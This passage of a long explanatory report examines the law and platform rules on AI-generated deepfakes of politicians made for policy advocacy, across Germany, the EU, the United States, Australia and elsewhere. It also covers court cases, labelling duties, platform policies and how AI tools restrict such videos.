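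According to *Voice clones by AI in court*, a commentary by the law firm HÄRTING, the deciding question was whether a significant part of the audience would think that Lehmann had taken part or agreed. The court also considered his fame and the YouTuber's commercial interest. The award replaced the licence fee that Lehmann could have charged. Politicians do not license their voices to campaigners, so a similar award against an advocacy group seems unlikely. An order to stop using the clone is more plausible, and what the audience would think would also matter there. If a voice clone regularly states that the politician is not speaking, few listeners would think the politician had consented.

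### A criminal conviction over a photograph

Makers of fakes can also face prosecution in Germany. On 27 January 2024, Holocaust Remembrance Day, the interior ministry posted a picture of its minister, Nancy Faeser, holding a sheet of paper with the words "We remember". A month later the editor of a right-wing online publication posted the picture with the words changed to "I hate freedom of opinion" and a headline saying that she hated it. The post had 13,275 views when the police recorded it. The judgment, AG Bamberg's *Verleumdung der Bundesinnenministerin durch ein verändertes Foto* (2025), doesn't mention AI, and simple editing would have been enough to make the picture, but the case is relevant because the court had to decide what a viewer would believe.

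The local court in Bamberg judged the post by how an unbiased and reasonable average audience would understand it, not by how regular followers would, since they might be used to satirical exaggeration on the account. The post stood alone, referred to no earlier event and gave no hint of satire. The new text sat at a slightly wrong angle on a slightly different background, but the court thought people would notice this only if they looked closely. It concluded that the editor had knowingly accepted the risk of deceiving them. The court rejected the defence of free opinion because it regarded the picture as a false statement of fact, and the defence of artistic freedom because the satire was not recognisable.

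On 7 April 2025 the Bamberg court sentenced him to seven months in prison, suspended, for defaming a person in political life. The minimum sentence for that offence is six months, which ruled out a fine. The judgment is weak authority for other cases because the court is one of first instance, and an appeal reopens both the facts and the law.

The parliamentary report gives a reason to doubt that the same offence covers a fake speech. It describes a deepfake in which a minister seems to admit taking drugs. The legal experts it cites argue that the maker could not be guilty of this kind of defamation, because it requires someone other than the victim to spread the falsehood, and in the deepfake the minister seems to be speaking about herself. The maker might instead be guilty of insult. The Bamberg court avoided this difficulty by treating the picture as the editor's own claim that the scene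 had happened, which his headline made easier. A video without commentary would test the point more directly. The falsehood must also make the victim seem contemptible, which most fake policy speeches would not do, since a minister is not contemptible for supporting a carbon tax.

### What the European Court of Human Rights has protected

If the collective exhausted its appeals in Germany, it could apply to the European Court of Human Rights. The court regards satire as artistic expression and social commentary that provokes by distorting reality, and it examines any restriction of satire with particular care. It does not appear to have ruled on a deepfake of a politician, but several of its judgments address similar issues.

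- In Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria (2007), Austrian courts had banned a gallery from showing a painting in which public figures, including a politician, took part in an orgy. The heads came from newspaper photographs. By four votes to three, the Strasbourg judges found that the ban violated freedom of expression, since nobody could take the scene for reality.
- In Nikowitz and Verlagsgruppe News v. Austria (2007), a magazine had invented a quotation in which the skier Stephan Eberharter rejoiced at a rival's broken leg. The Austrian courts thought that average readers would miss the joke. The Strasbourg court disagreed and found a violation.
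- In Alves da Silva v. Portugal (2009), a man had driven around during carnival with a puppet of the mayor and recorded messages hinting at corruption. His conviction for defamation violated the convention, because hardly anyone would take such a performance literally.

The second case helps the collective most, because the court protected invented words and trusted readers more than the Bamberg court did. But readers of a satirical column know that a columnist wrote it, while a video with the chancellor's face and voice has no similar reminder of its author. In all three cases the judges thought the audience could see the exaggeration, and none of the rulings protects a fiction that people can reasonably take as a record.

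Someone who only passes on a fake may have a better defence. In Salov v. Ukraine (2005), a lawyer had distributed a few copies of a forged newspaper reporting that President Leonid Kuchma, a candidate for re-election, had died. The European Court of Human Rights found that the lawyer's conviction violated his freedom of expression, partly because he had not made the forgery and the Ukrainian courts had not proved that he meant to deceive voters.

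### The German and American tests

German and American judges both ask what a reasonable viewer would believe, but the answer has different consequences. In the United States, Hustler v. Falwell protects a parody that nobody could take as fact, and a realistic fake is still lawful unless it causes a recognised harm such as defamation or fraud. In Germany, false attribution can itself be the harm, so a claimant need not prove a damaged reputation or financial loss, and a good cause does not excuse a fake that viewers cannot recognise. The German government can bring the claim itself, whereas an American government could not sue for libel. A German court can also ban the video within weeks or months, while American judges rarely ban speech before a trial. The California judge who blocked the state's deepfake law feared that a compulsory notice would ruin the joke, but the Berlin judges held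 the artists responsible for making the joke clear. Without a label, the Wilmès speech would therefore probably be lawful in the United States and risky in Germany, and a clear notice throughout the video would remove most of that risk.

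## Which laws require campaigners to disclose or withhold such a video?

The Berlin judges decided the Scholz case under a general rule about names, but legislatures have also written rules specifically for deepfakes. Whether a campaigner must label a video or keep it offline depends on the conditions under which each rule applies. Some laws apply because of the content, such as a realistic imitation of a real person. Others apply only if the video concerns a candidate, only during an election window, or only if somebody paid for it. Many combine several of these conditions.

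Issue advocates meet the conditions on timing, electoral content and payment less often than candidates do. For example, a group that wants to end gambling advertising can release its video in any month, never mention a vote, and post it for free.

| Trigger | Examples | Does the law apply to an unpaid policy video between elections? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | EU AI Act, French penal code | Yes, though the EU duty exempts private individuals |
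| Candidate or ballot measure | Florida, Texas | Rarely |
| Calendar | Texas, New South Wales, South Korea's ban | No |
| Payment | Most duties in the EU's political advertising regulation | No |

### The European Union's labelling duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the material is AI-made or AI-altered. The duty applies even outside elections and to unpaid material. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026).

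The Act's definition covers only material that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on applying it, which do not bind the courts. One of their examples of a deepfake is an AI-generated video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech to an audience. The maker's intentions are irrelevant. The assessment must also consider everyone who can be expected to see the clip, including children, older people and people who know little about AI, whereas the Bamberg court considered a reasonable average audience. An advocate therefore cannot rely on clues that only attentive viewers would notice, such as the changed room behind De Correspondent's fake Rutte.

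Private individuals are exempt, and the Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. Neither an incorporated campaign group nor a volunteer who makes a video on its behalf can use this exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a supporter of a loose network such as Extinction Rebellion makes a video on her own initiative and the network then spreads it. Viewers are equally likely to believe the speech whether a charity or an exempt student made it.

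#### The lighter duty for art and satire

A deepfake in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work must still be disclosed, but its maker can do this in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission's example of satire is an altered image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock their policies. The video of Peter Dutton dancing for nuclear power would probably qualify.

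The climate speeches would probably need the ordinary label today. Their makers could argue that they are fiction, which the Commission defines as a cultural work with an imaginary but lifelike setting. But the guidelines exclude any work whose nature may be unclear to its audience. They also treat a deepfake that both informs and entertains as informative, and De Correspondent used a fictional speech to tell people facts about the climate.

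It is also uncertain where the lighter disclosure may go. DLA Piper says makers can put it in the end credits or in exhibition notes, but the Commission still holds them to Article 50(5), which requires that viewers receive the information no later than their first exposure to the material. Someone who watches half of a satirical clip on a phone has been exposed to it but hasn't seen the credits.

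#### The code and the official label

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how to label AI-generated content. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while others have to show that their own measures are adequate. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes a commitment to put the label in the content itself, where people will notice it under normal conditions. DLA Piper gives a top corner of a video as an example. Audio needs a spoken notice at the start, and long videos should repeat the label at intervals for people who join late or see only a fragment. A two-minute speech is hardly a long video, so its maker might show the label only once, and the label could be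 lost when someone cuts the clip.

The official icon is the letters "AI". CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that people recognised it better with a word such as "modified" beside it. The icon is optional, and using it does not prove compliance. Like Florida's label, it does not show whether the event happened, and Article 50(4) does not require a campaigner to add that the prime minister never gave the speech.

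A correctly labelled deepfake can still be unlawful, because the guidelines leave personality rights, data protection and copyright law in place. The German claims described earlier can therefore be brought against a labelled video, though a clear notice weakens them.

#### Political advertising that is not about elections

Another EU regulation, 2024/900, has applied in full since October 2025. It treats a message as political advertising if it is likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum or "a legislative or regulatory process" at any level of government. A campaign for a gambling-advertising ban therefore fits the definition even when no election is approaching.

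The definition covers messages normally produced for payment, in-house or as part of a political advertising campaign, but not opinions that people express in a personal capacity. Most of the duties fall on businesses that prepare, place or publish advertising as a paid service, so an unpaid post on a group's own account triggers few of them. A paid ad must identify its sponsor and the law or vote it concerns, and link to details such as the amount spent. These disclosures need not reveal that the politician in the ad is AI-generated.

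National law can be stricter. According to DLA Piper, Article 226-8 of the French penal code has since May 2024 made it an offence to share AI-made content showing a person's image or words without their consent, unless the artificial origin is obvious or expressly disclosed in the content. The offence also applies outside elections and to unpaid content, and private individuals are not exempt.

### State laws in the United States

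Federal law did not regulate AI in political ads as the 2026 midterms approached, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026). Most states have their own laws, though the counts differ. Roth and Gotsis count 26 states, of which 24 require a disclosure and two, Minnesota and Texas, ban some deepfakes before elections. FiftyPlusOne cites a later count of at least 29 by the National Conference of State Legislatures. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a law firm's alert, counts more than 30 by June 2026, including any state whose law on AI-generated media applies to political advertising. It adds that Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's hidden data.

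These laws mostly concern elections. Florida, for example, requires a disclaimer when AI-made content in a political ad appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen, and the maker intended to injure a candidate or deceive people about a ballot issue. Because it includes ballot issues, the law covers some policy campaigns, but not one that lobbies legislators directly.

Texas has a narrower law, dating from 2019. It is an offence to make a deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election, if the person intends to deceive and also to injure a candidate or influence the result. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. The law covers only video, so it doesn't apply to a voice clone on its own. In January 2026 Senator John Cornyn posted an AI-generated video of his primary rival Wesley Hunt as a show dog, without any disclosure, according to The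 Texas Tribune (2026). The primary was 41 days away, so the video fell outside the 30-day window. A bill that would have required disclosure passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the state Senate.

The gap for issue advocacy is partly deliberate. In Federal Election Commission v. Wisconsin Right to Life (2007), the Supreme Court limited the government's power to restrict issue ads. Congress may treat an ad as electioneering only if it cannot reasonably be interpreted as anything but an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. A legislature that extends its deepfake law to policy campaigns would therefore restrict speech with stronger constitutional protection than election ads have, and courts have already struck down several election deepfake laws.

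Enforcement is at an early stage. OPB (2026) reports that Oregon's Secretary of State was investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who posted AI videos on social media during his unsuccessful campaign for a Republican nomination to Congress. The case may help settle how a statute on political ads applies to social media posts, but because Lockwood was a candidate, it will be less useful for understanding how the law applies to groups that don't support one.

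### Federal rules on cloned voices, and the stalled bills

Phone calls that use a cloned voice are the main case in which American law restricts issue advocates all year round. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A group therefore needs a person's prior consent before it calls their mobile phone with an AI-generated version of a governor's voice, whatever the message. It can make non-commercial calls to a home landline without consent, but only three times in 30 days, and every call must identify who is responsible for it. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate, so 10,000 unlawful calls could cost the group at least $5 million.

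The ruling requires consent to the call but no statement that the voice is a clone, so someone who agreed to hear from a charity could still believe that the governor had recorded the message. Trial judges also need not follow the ruling, because the Supreme Court held in McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson (2025) that the FCC's interpretation of the Act does not bind them.

In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring radio and television stations to announce when a political ad contains AI-generated material. The proposal covered issue ads as well as candidates' ads, so it would have extended disclosure to some policy advocacy, but the agency does not appear to have adopted it. The Federal Election Commission declined that year to write new rules, noting that the existing ban on candidates fraudulently impersonating one another applies whatever technology they use.

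Congress has considered several bills without passing them. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban deceptive AI-made media of candidates for federal office. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, with exceptions that include commentary, satire and parody. Of the two, only the NO FAKES Act would apply to a policy video about someone who isn't running for office.

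Federal law could also override the state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed such legislation, so campaigners still have to check each state's law.

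### How many American ads disclose their use of AI

The Wesleyan Media Project's counts suggest that disclosure became less common as the 2026 campaign went on. The May figure comes from the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and the September figure from a later update. The October figure comes from the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), as reported in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

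| Count published or running to | Ads identified as using AI | Share without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | 52% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | 69% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than 70% |

About 73% of the ads the project added between May and September had no disclaimer. Ads without disclaimers were also more expensive, and accounted for 78% of the spending in the September count.

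These figures measure how often ads disclosed their use of AI, not how often they complied with the law. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) blames the patchwork of state laws for the missing disclosures. Many of the ads probably ran where no law required a disclosure. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, a use that few deepfake laws cover. Nobody has published the share of ads that lacked a legally required disclosure.

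The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher, because the researchers found ads partly by searching for disclaimers and missed any unlabelled ad whose AI use nobody spotted.

The figures provide little information about issue advocacy. In September, 80% of the ads came from Republican candidates or groups and 11% from the Democratic side. The remaining 9%, about 15 ads, included both issue ads and ads from independent candidates. The project tracks paid advertising, so its data would not include a video like the one of Wilmès, which its makers posted and supporters shared.

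### Australia's short but strict bans

The New South Wales law of March 2026 created two offences. Roth and Gotsis explain that both apply from the day the writ for the election is issued until 6 pm on election day, usually about three weeks. The first is publishing AI-generated electoral material in which a real person appears to do something they did not do. Individuals face a fine of up to $6,600, up to six months in prison, or both, and organisations face a fine of up to $33,000. The second covers material depicting invented people, events or places that a reasonable person would think were real, and carries lower fines.

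Only the second offence has an exception for labelled material. A campaigner who fabricates a speech by the state premier commits the first offence even if the video is prominently labelled as fictional, unless the premier has consented in writing. People who share a video have a defence if they had no part in its content and could not reasonably have known that it broke the rule. Cartoons and animated drawings are exempt.

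The ban also applies to policy campaigns. Electoral material includes anything that could influence how someone votes, so a video of a fake premier promising to end gambling advertising probably qualifies even if it doesn't mention the election. In Texas, by contrast, prosecutors would have to prove that the maker intended to influence the election result.

Australia's constitution has no equivalent of the First Amendment, but the High Court has held that it implies a freedom of political communication. A law that burdens this freedom must have a legitimate purpose and be reasonably suited to achieving it. In 2013 the court struck down a New South Wales ban on political donations from anyone except enrolled voters, partly because the ban was so broad. The state's opposition argued that the deepfake offences would also breach the freedom, and proposed a defence of substantial truth or fair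 comment. The government refused, saying the bill was targeted enough to protect robust debate, satire and parody.

The opposition has a reasonable case against the wording, which includes no defence for satire, so a photorealistic parody that nobody could believe is as unlawful as a convincing forgery. In 2021 the legal scholar Ray proposed a narrower offence for inaccurate or misleading altered images, with a defence for comedy, satire or education when the image is marked as altered. In the government's favour, the ban applies only for a few weeks, when a correction may come too late, and advocates can still make the same argument in their own voices.

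South Australia has prohibited similar deepfakes in electoral advertisements since 2024, with fines of up to $5,000 for an individual and $10,000 for an organisation. A national bill that year would have banned misleading depictions of candidates in election periods, mainly in paid material, but exempted communications whose main purpose was satirical, educational or artistic. It lapsed when parliament was dissolved in March 2025.

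David Pocock's bill of November 2025 would apply at any time, not only during an election window. It would let people complain about AI-generated content on any subject that uses their face or voice without consent, and let Australia's online safety regulator order platforms to remove it. Parliament had not debated the bill by 21 April 2026. Without an exception for political comment, it would apply to videos like those Pocock made of Albanese and Dutton.

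### The United Kingdom and three other approaches

The United Kingdom has no statute aimed at political deepfakes. The Communications Act 2003 bans television and radio ads that seek to change the law, so a campaign's paid video would run online, where the rules are looser. The Elections Act 2022 requires some online political material to carry an imprint, a notice naming who published it. For unpaid posts, this requirement applies to election material published by parties, candidates, registered campaigners and similar bodies. The imprint does not show whether the footage is genuine.

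Older offences are no better suited to such a video. The Representation of the People Act 1983 prohibits false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, but a policy announcement is not a statement about either. The false communications offence in the Online Safety Act 2023 applies only if the sender intends to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. The government introduced a Representation of the People Bill in February 2026, mainly to lower the voting age to 16 and reform electoral registration and campaign finance. As introduced, it does not appear to include an offence of making a political deepfake.

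South Korea has one of the strictest election rules. Under an amendment passed in December 2023, its election law bans campaign deepfakes during the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labeled, and requires a label at other times. India relies on labels whether or not an election is near. Rules in force since February 2026 require platforms to label realistic synthetic audio and video, and its election commission separately instructs parties to put a notice over at least 10% of the picture.

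In 2025, Denmark's government proposed changing copyright law to let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their looks or voice that others share without consent. The maker would commit no crime, but authorities could fine those who fail to remove the material. In April 2026, Roth and Gotsis expected the changes to take effect that July.

### One gambling video under four laws

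Suppose a small charity makes a realistic video in which the head of government announces a ban on gambling advertising. It posts the video on its own social media account, pays nothing to promote it and adds no label. The next election is six months away. The head of government is the governor in Texas, the premier in New South Wales, the chancellor in Germany and the prime minister in the United Kingdom.

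| Place | Posted six months before the election | Posted two weeks before | What a clear label would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Probably no offence | An offence only if the charity meant to deceive viewers and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Strong evidence that the charity did not mean to deceive |
| New South Wales | No offence under the deepfake law | An offence without the premier's written consent | Nothing under this law |
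| Germany | Breach of the AI Act | Breach of the AI Act | Fulfils the disclosure duty and weakens the government's claim over its name |
| United Kingdom | No deepfake law applies | No deepfake law applies | Nothing under election law |

The Texas statute's 30-day window applies before any election, not only the governor's. A video posted on 3 May 2026, six months before the general election, would have fallen within 30 days of the state's primary runoffs on 26 May. The charity would still have had a good defence, since it wanted a law passed and had no stake in the runoffs.

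In New South Wales, the video may become a problem once the election period begins, because the offence covers publishing or distributing it during that period. The charity would be reckless to share it again then. It would also be prudent to take the video down beforehand, because a court might treat a post that stays online as continuing publication.

The rules in Germany depend on the maker's status but not on the date. A private citizen who made the same clip for her own account would have no duty under the AI Act to label it. If viewers might take the announcement as official, the government could still seek an injunction against her, as it did against the Centre for Political Beauty.

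In the United Kingdom, the prime minister would have to seek a remedy outside election law, perhaps in defamation or data protection, and he would find it difficult to argue that a false announcement of a popular policy had damaged his reputation. In France, publishing the unlabelled clip would be an offence even outside an election period if it depicted a French politician without consent.

The charity could also have a duty under EU law. The Commission's guidelines apply the EU rule to makers outside the Union who foresee that people in it will see their deepfakes, for example because they post them on the globally accessible internet. Read literally, this requires the Texan charity to label a video about its own governor, though a European regulator would have little reason to pursue the charity.

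## What do platforms and AI companies allow?

The charity with the gambling video would also have to follow the rules of the companies that host it and those whose software made it. These rules apply between elections and to private individuals, whom the EU's labelling duty exempts. A platform can also take a video down without a court order.

### Rules for unpaid posts

TikTok's rule comes closest to covering advocacy deepfakes. Its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) reproduces the guidelines it filed with California's attorney general in April 2026. They required a label on AI content showing realistic people or scenes and banned AI content that misleads viewers about a matter of public importance. Examples included a political endorsement that never happened and a public figure taking political stances or commenting on issues "they haven't actually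 addressed". The Wilmès speech closely fits that description. TikTok did not require proof of harm, and it warned that labelled content could still break the rule.

A maker could still argue that a speech with a prominent notice on screen misleads nobody. AI clips of James Talarico reading his own posts would probably have been acceptable with a label, because he had taken those positions. TikTok also allowed "humor or art", which would help a clip of Dutton dancing more than a solemn speech about sea levels. Makers needed consent to use a private individual's likeness, but not a politician's.

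TikTok replaced this text on 24 September 2026, according to *Community Guidelines* (2026), a log of changes to the rules. Rodrigue's *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (2026) reports that the new version still requires labels, including for voice clones, and still bans AI content that could seriously mislead people about public issues, even if it is labelled. Her summary omits the examples about political stances, but TikTok's rules for the Israeli election of October 2026 suggest that the company still restricts fabricated stances. The Jerusalem Post's *TikTok sets policy for AI-generated content ahead of Israel's Knesset elections* reported in July that TikTok might remove a fabricated video of a politician reversing their position, and that a label would not exempt content that could mislead voters.

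YouTube relies more on disclosure. According to its *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, uploaders must declare realistic AI content that makes a real person appear to say something they didn't. YouTube then labels the video and promises that the declaration won't limit its audience. Because the rule applies only to realistic content, it covers photorealistic parody but not cartoons.

YouTube changed the question on its upload form in May 2026, according to MiniMatters' *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026*. The old question was whether the content made a real person appear to do something they had not done. The new one is whether the uploader used AI to create that effect. Someone who remade the Flemish social democrats' Trump video today with ordinary effects software could truthfully answer no.

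YouTube sets a much higher bar for removal. In March 2025, its *Misinformation policies* prohibited doctored footage only if it misled users and might pose "a serious risk of egregious harm". Its *Elections misinformation policies* included the same condition in March 2026. A forged evacuation order could pose such a risk. A fake video of a prime minister promising a citizens' assembly would mislead people about government policy, but it is hard to see what egregious harm would follow.

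From January 2020, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, banned AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said, except parody and satire. This rule would have covered the Wilmès speech. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, criticised the policy as incoherent in February 2024, partly because it covered invented speech but not invented actions. In July 2024, Meta stopped removing videos just for containing invented speech. Users must now label photorealistic video and realistic audio, and Meta can add a more prominent label where the risk of deceiving the public on an important matter is especially high. Meta removes a fake only if the content breaks another rule, such as those on voter interference or harassment.

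X's April 2023 policy applied to fakes that were both deceptive and likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues or serious harm. It did not require every maker of a fake to label it. X allowed satire that did not cause significant confusion about whether the media was authentic. Elon Musk appeared to break that rule when he reposted the Kamala Harris video without the word "parody", but X left the post up.

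Rules based on harm don't cover most fake policy speeches, because a fake speech about gambling advertising causes no obvious harm even if viewers believe it. TikTok's rule covers them because it treats falsely attributing a political position to someone as deceptive in itself. That protects viewers better, but moderators must decide which views a politician has really expressed, and the rule could lead them to remove David Pocock's demonstration along with malicious forgeries.

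### What a politician can ask YouTube to do

A politician can also complain to YouTube that a fake uses their face or voice. YouTube considers whether the maker disclosed the alteration, whether the person is identifiable, how realistic the content is, and whether it has value as parody, satire or a contribution to the public interest. It also considers whether a public figure appears in a "sensitive behavior", such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or political candidate, but its examples don't include endorsing a policy. A realistic, unlabelled speech would still be vulnerable to removal, though disclosing the alteration and addressing a current political question would both count in its favour.

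Under this process, normally only the person depicted or a legal representative can complain. A viewer who believed the speech cannot, and neither can a company. Officials who want to protect the government's name, as in the Scholz case, would have to find another route.

Since 10 March 2026, YouTube has let some officials, candidates and journalists use a tool that searches for AI-generated versions of their faces, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). According to Net Influencer's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Government Officials, Journalists, and Political Candidates*, a politician submits a video selfie and a government identity document and waits up to five days for approval. The software then scans newly uploaded videos for matching AI-generated faces, and the politician reviews the results and can request removal.

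A likeness match doesn't guarantee removal, because YouTube promised in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* to keep protecting parody and satire, including when they criticise world leaders. YouTube's face search would also probably miss Kenneth Lurt's video of Jill Biden, which laid a cloned voice over largely genuine pictures. She could still complain manually. In Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025), a YouTube vice president said the existing privacy process covered both face and voice.

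### Paid promotion

Companies are stricter when someone pays to spread the video. Since January 2024, Meta has required advertisers to disclose photorealistic or realistic-sounding fakes of real people in ads about elections, politics and social issues. Social issue ads include many policy campaigns that never mention a candidate. Meta adds a notice to the ad and to its public ad library, and rejects ads whose makers hide the alteration.

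Since November 2023, Google has required election ads that contain realistic synthetic people or events to carry a prominent disclosure. In the United States, it counts any ad featuring a serving federal or state officeholder as an election ad. The rule therefore covers an ad with a realistic AI-generated depiction of a sitting governor, even if the ad is about flood defences. Google's general advertising rules also forbid deceptively doctored media about politics or social issues.

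TikTok has refused political ads, including ads about issues, since 2019, and the guidelines filed in April 2026 extended the ban to creators whom a campaign pays. For the ads TikTok accepts, its *Misleading and false content* (2025) requires a label on significant AI alterations and forbids misusing a public figure's likeness without permission, such as in a false endorsement. In the United States, X resumed accepting ads about causes in January 2023 and candidates' ads that August.

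| Platform | Unpaid realistic speech | Main ground for removal | Paid issue campaign outside the EU | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Label required | Misleads about a matter of public importance | Banned | Humour and art allowed |
| YouTube and Google Ads | Declaration required | Misleads and risks egregious harm, or a successful privacy complaint | Disclosure required if the ad counts as an election ad | Weighs against removal |
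| Meta | Label required | Breaks another rule | Disclosure required | No general exemption from labelling |
| X (2023 policy) | No general duty to label | Deceives and is likely to cause confusion or serious harm | Allowed in the United States | Allowed unless it causes significant confusion |

In the European Union, campaign groups have lost most of these paid routes. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads there before the EU's political advertising regulation took full effect, and Meta followed in October 2025. Both companies blamed the regulation's demands and legal uncertainty. Meta's withdrawal covers social issues as well as elections, so a Belgian climate group can't pay to promote an AI-generated depiction of the prime minister on Facebook or Instagram, or even the same script read by its own activists.

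Groups can still publish unpaid posts, which favours those with many supporters, such as Extinction Rebellion, over small charities that would have bought ads. It also means advocacy videos spread more through copying and resharing, where labels are most easily lost. A group that discovers it has misled viewers can't buy ads to show them a correction if the correction itself promotes the cause.

### Rules of the tools

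Some AI companies try to stop the video before it exists. They do so in quite different ways.

Google's generative AI policy, revised in December 2024, prohibits impersonating someone without explicit disclosure in order to deceive. Read alone, this rule permits an openly fictional speech, and Google allows exceptions for educational or artistic purposes. Google's software can be stricter than its policy. On its cloud service, a filter for the video model Veo rejects requests for photorealistic footage of prominent people unless the customer has approval, whether or not the customer intends to deceive.

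OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 bar using someone's photorealistic image or voice without their consent in ways that could confuse people about authenticity. When OpenAI launched the video app Sora 2 a month earlier, it blocked depictions of public figures unless they had recorded themselves and chosen who could use their likeness. Neither Wilmès nor Scholz would have agreed in advance to a speech written by activists. The usage policies also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, so a group seeking a new law could break them even with a video that shows no politician.

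ElevenLabs, the voice company whose software Lurt used, forbids cloning a voice without consent or a legal right. In early 2024 it added a list of voices that its software will not clone, beginning with candidates in presidential and prime ministerial elections in the United States and Britain. A blocklist works without anyone judging the script, but it protects only the people the company includes. A list of candidates would not have covered Jill Biden, or Wilmès, who was not running for election when the Belgian video appeared. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six voice tools in May 2024, ElevenLabs blocked the American and British politicians but not some leading politicians elsewhere in Europe. Across all six tools, 193 of 240 attempts produced a convincing clone.

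Consent rules are weak if the company takes the customer's word for it. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, found that four of six voice-cloning services, including ElevenLabs, had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. Customers only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration.

xAI, Musk's AI company, placed fewer obstacles in the way. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 told customers not to violate a person's privacy or right of publicity, without a specific rule on politicians. Its Grok image generator had readily produced pictures of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in August 2024. The restrictions that followed a scandal in January 2026 concerned sexualised pictures of real people, which has little bearing on a fake policy speech.

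Anyone can download an open-weight model and make a video without a company's approval. Alibaba's Wan2.2-S2V, released in August 2025, animates a still photograph to match a recording of speech. Alibaba tells users of its Wan models not to spread misinformation, but it can't see what people make on their own computers, and the licence allows them to modify the software. Someone whom OpenAI turns away can combine such a model with a human impersonator, as De Correspondent did when it cast Remko Vrijdag as Mark Rutte. Blocking by the large companies still deters people in a hurry, but it is unlikely to stop an organised campaign.

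### How a label gets onto a video, and how it comes off

A platform can learn that a speech is synthetic from the person who uploads it, from data in the file, or from software that examines the picture and sound.

Most labels on advocacy videos depend on the uploader's honesty. YouTube says it may add labels itself, remove videos or cut off advertising income, but only for people who consistently fail to disclose. A disclosure also applies only to the original post, so anyone who downloads the video and uploads it again has to make a new one, and may not know that the speech is fake. TikTok's filed guidelines let makers use either its own label or a clear caption, sticker or watermark, but a caption is lost when the video is downloaded.

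Platforms can use data embedded in a file to identify AI-generated content without relying on the uploader to disclose it. Content Credentials, a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA, attach a signed record to a file stating which tool made it. YouTube labels content that carries such a record, and the uploader can't remove the label. But the record is separate from the image itself, so it is lost when someone makes a screen recording or a platform rewrites the file.

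An invisible watermark is a pattern inside the picture or sound, so it survives copying better. TikTok (2025) announced a test of these watermarks, and its rules for the Israeli election described ones designed to last through downloading, editing and reposting elsewhere. But only TikTok can read them, so they do little to help people who see a repost on Facebook.

Detection software doesn't need the maker's cooperation, but it makes many errors on a large platform. Suppose a platform had a video tool as accurate as the image software in the Canadian election study and ran it on a million clips, 10,000 of them deepfakes. It would correctly label 7,790 deepfakes and wrongly label 7,920 genuine clips. Wrong labels make viewers doubt true recordings, so platforms have good reason to let people contest them. YouTube usually lets uploaders remove a label that its detection software added if they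 answer "No" on the form, but dishonest makers can give the same answer.

### What the companies enforce

Audits suggest that platforms miss many fakes, even when the file contains evidence that it is AI-generated. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its Content Credentials intact to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, which it put in the description. The same month Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that about 30% of 516 AI-made test posts across several platforms were correctly labeled.

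Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded 61% in September 2026, which looks like progress, though part of the difference may come from which files they chose.

In 2025 the Oversight Board considered a recording in which two Iraqi Kurdish politicians seemed to discuss rigging an election, and decided that Meta should have labelled it as probably manipulated. Meta told the board that it could automatically label still images, but not video or audio. A cloned voice that an advocate posted on Meta's platforms would therefore have been reliably labelled only if the advocate disclosed it.

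Platforms can reverse their decisions to remove a video. YouTube took down the Centre for Political Beauty's fake Scholz speech and later restored it. Restoring the video did not make it lawful in Germany, where a court barred the collective from distributing it.

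## Can it be right to put words in a leader's mouth for a good cause?

It can be right, but less often than the makers of these videos suppose, and a good cause does little to justify it. Even a video that breaks no law or platform rule can wrong the viewers who believe it and the politician who has to answer for it.

### What defenders argue

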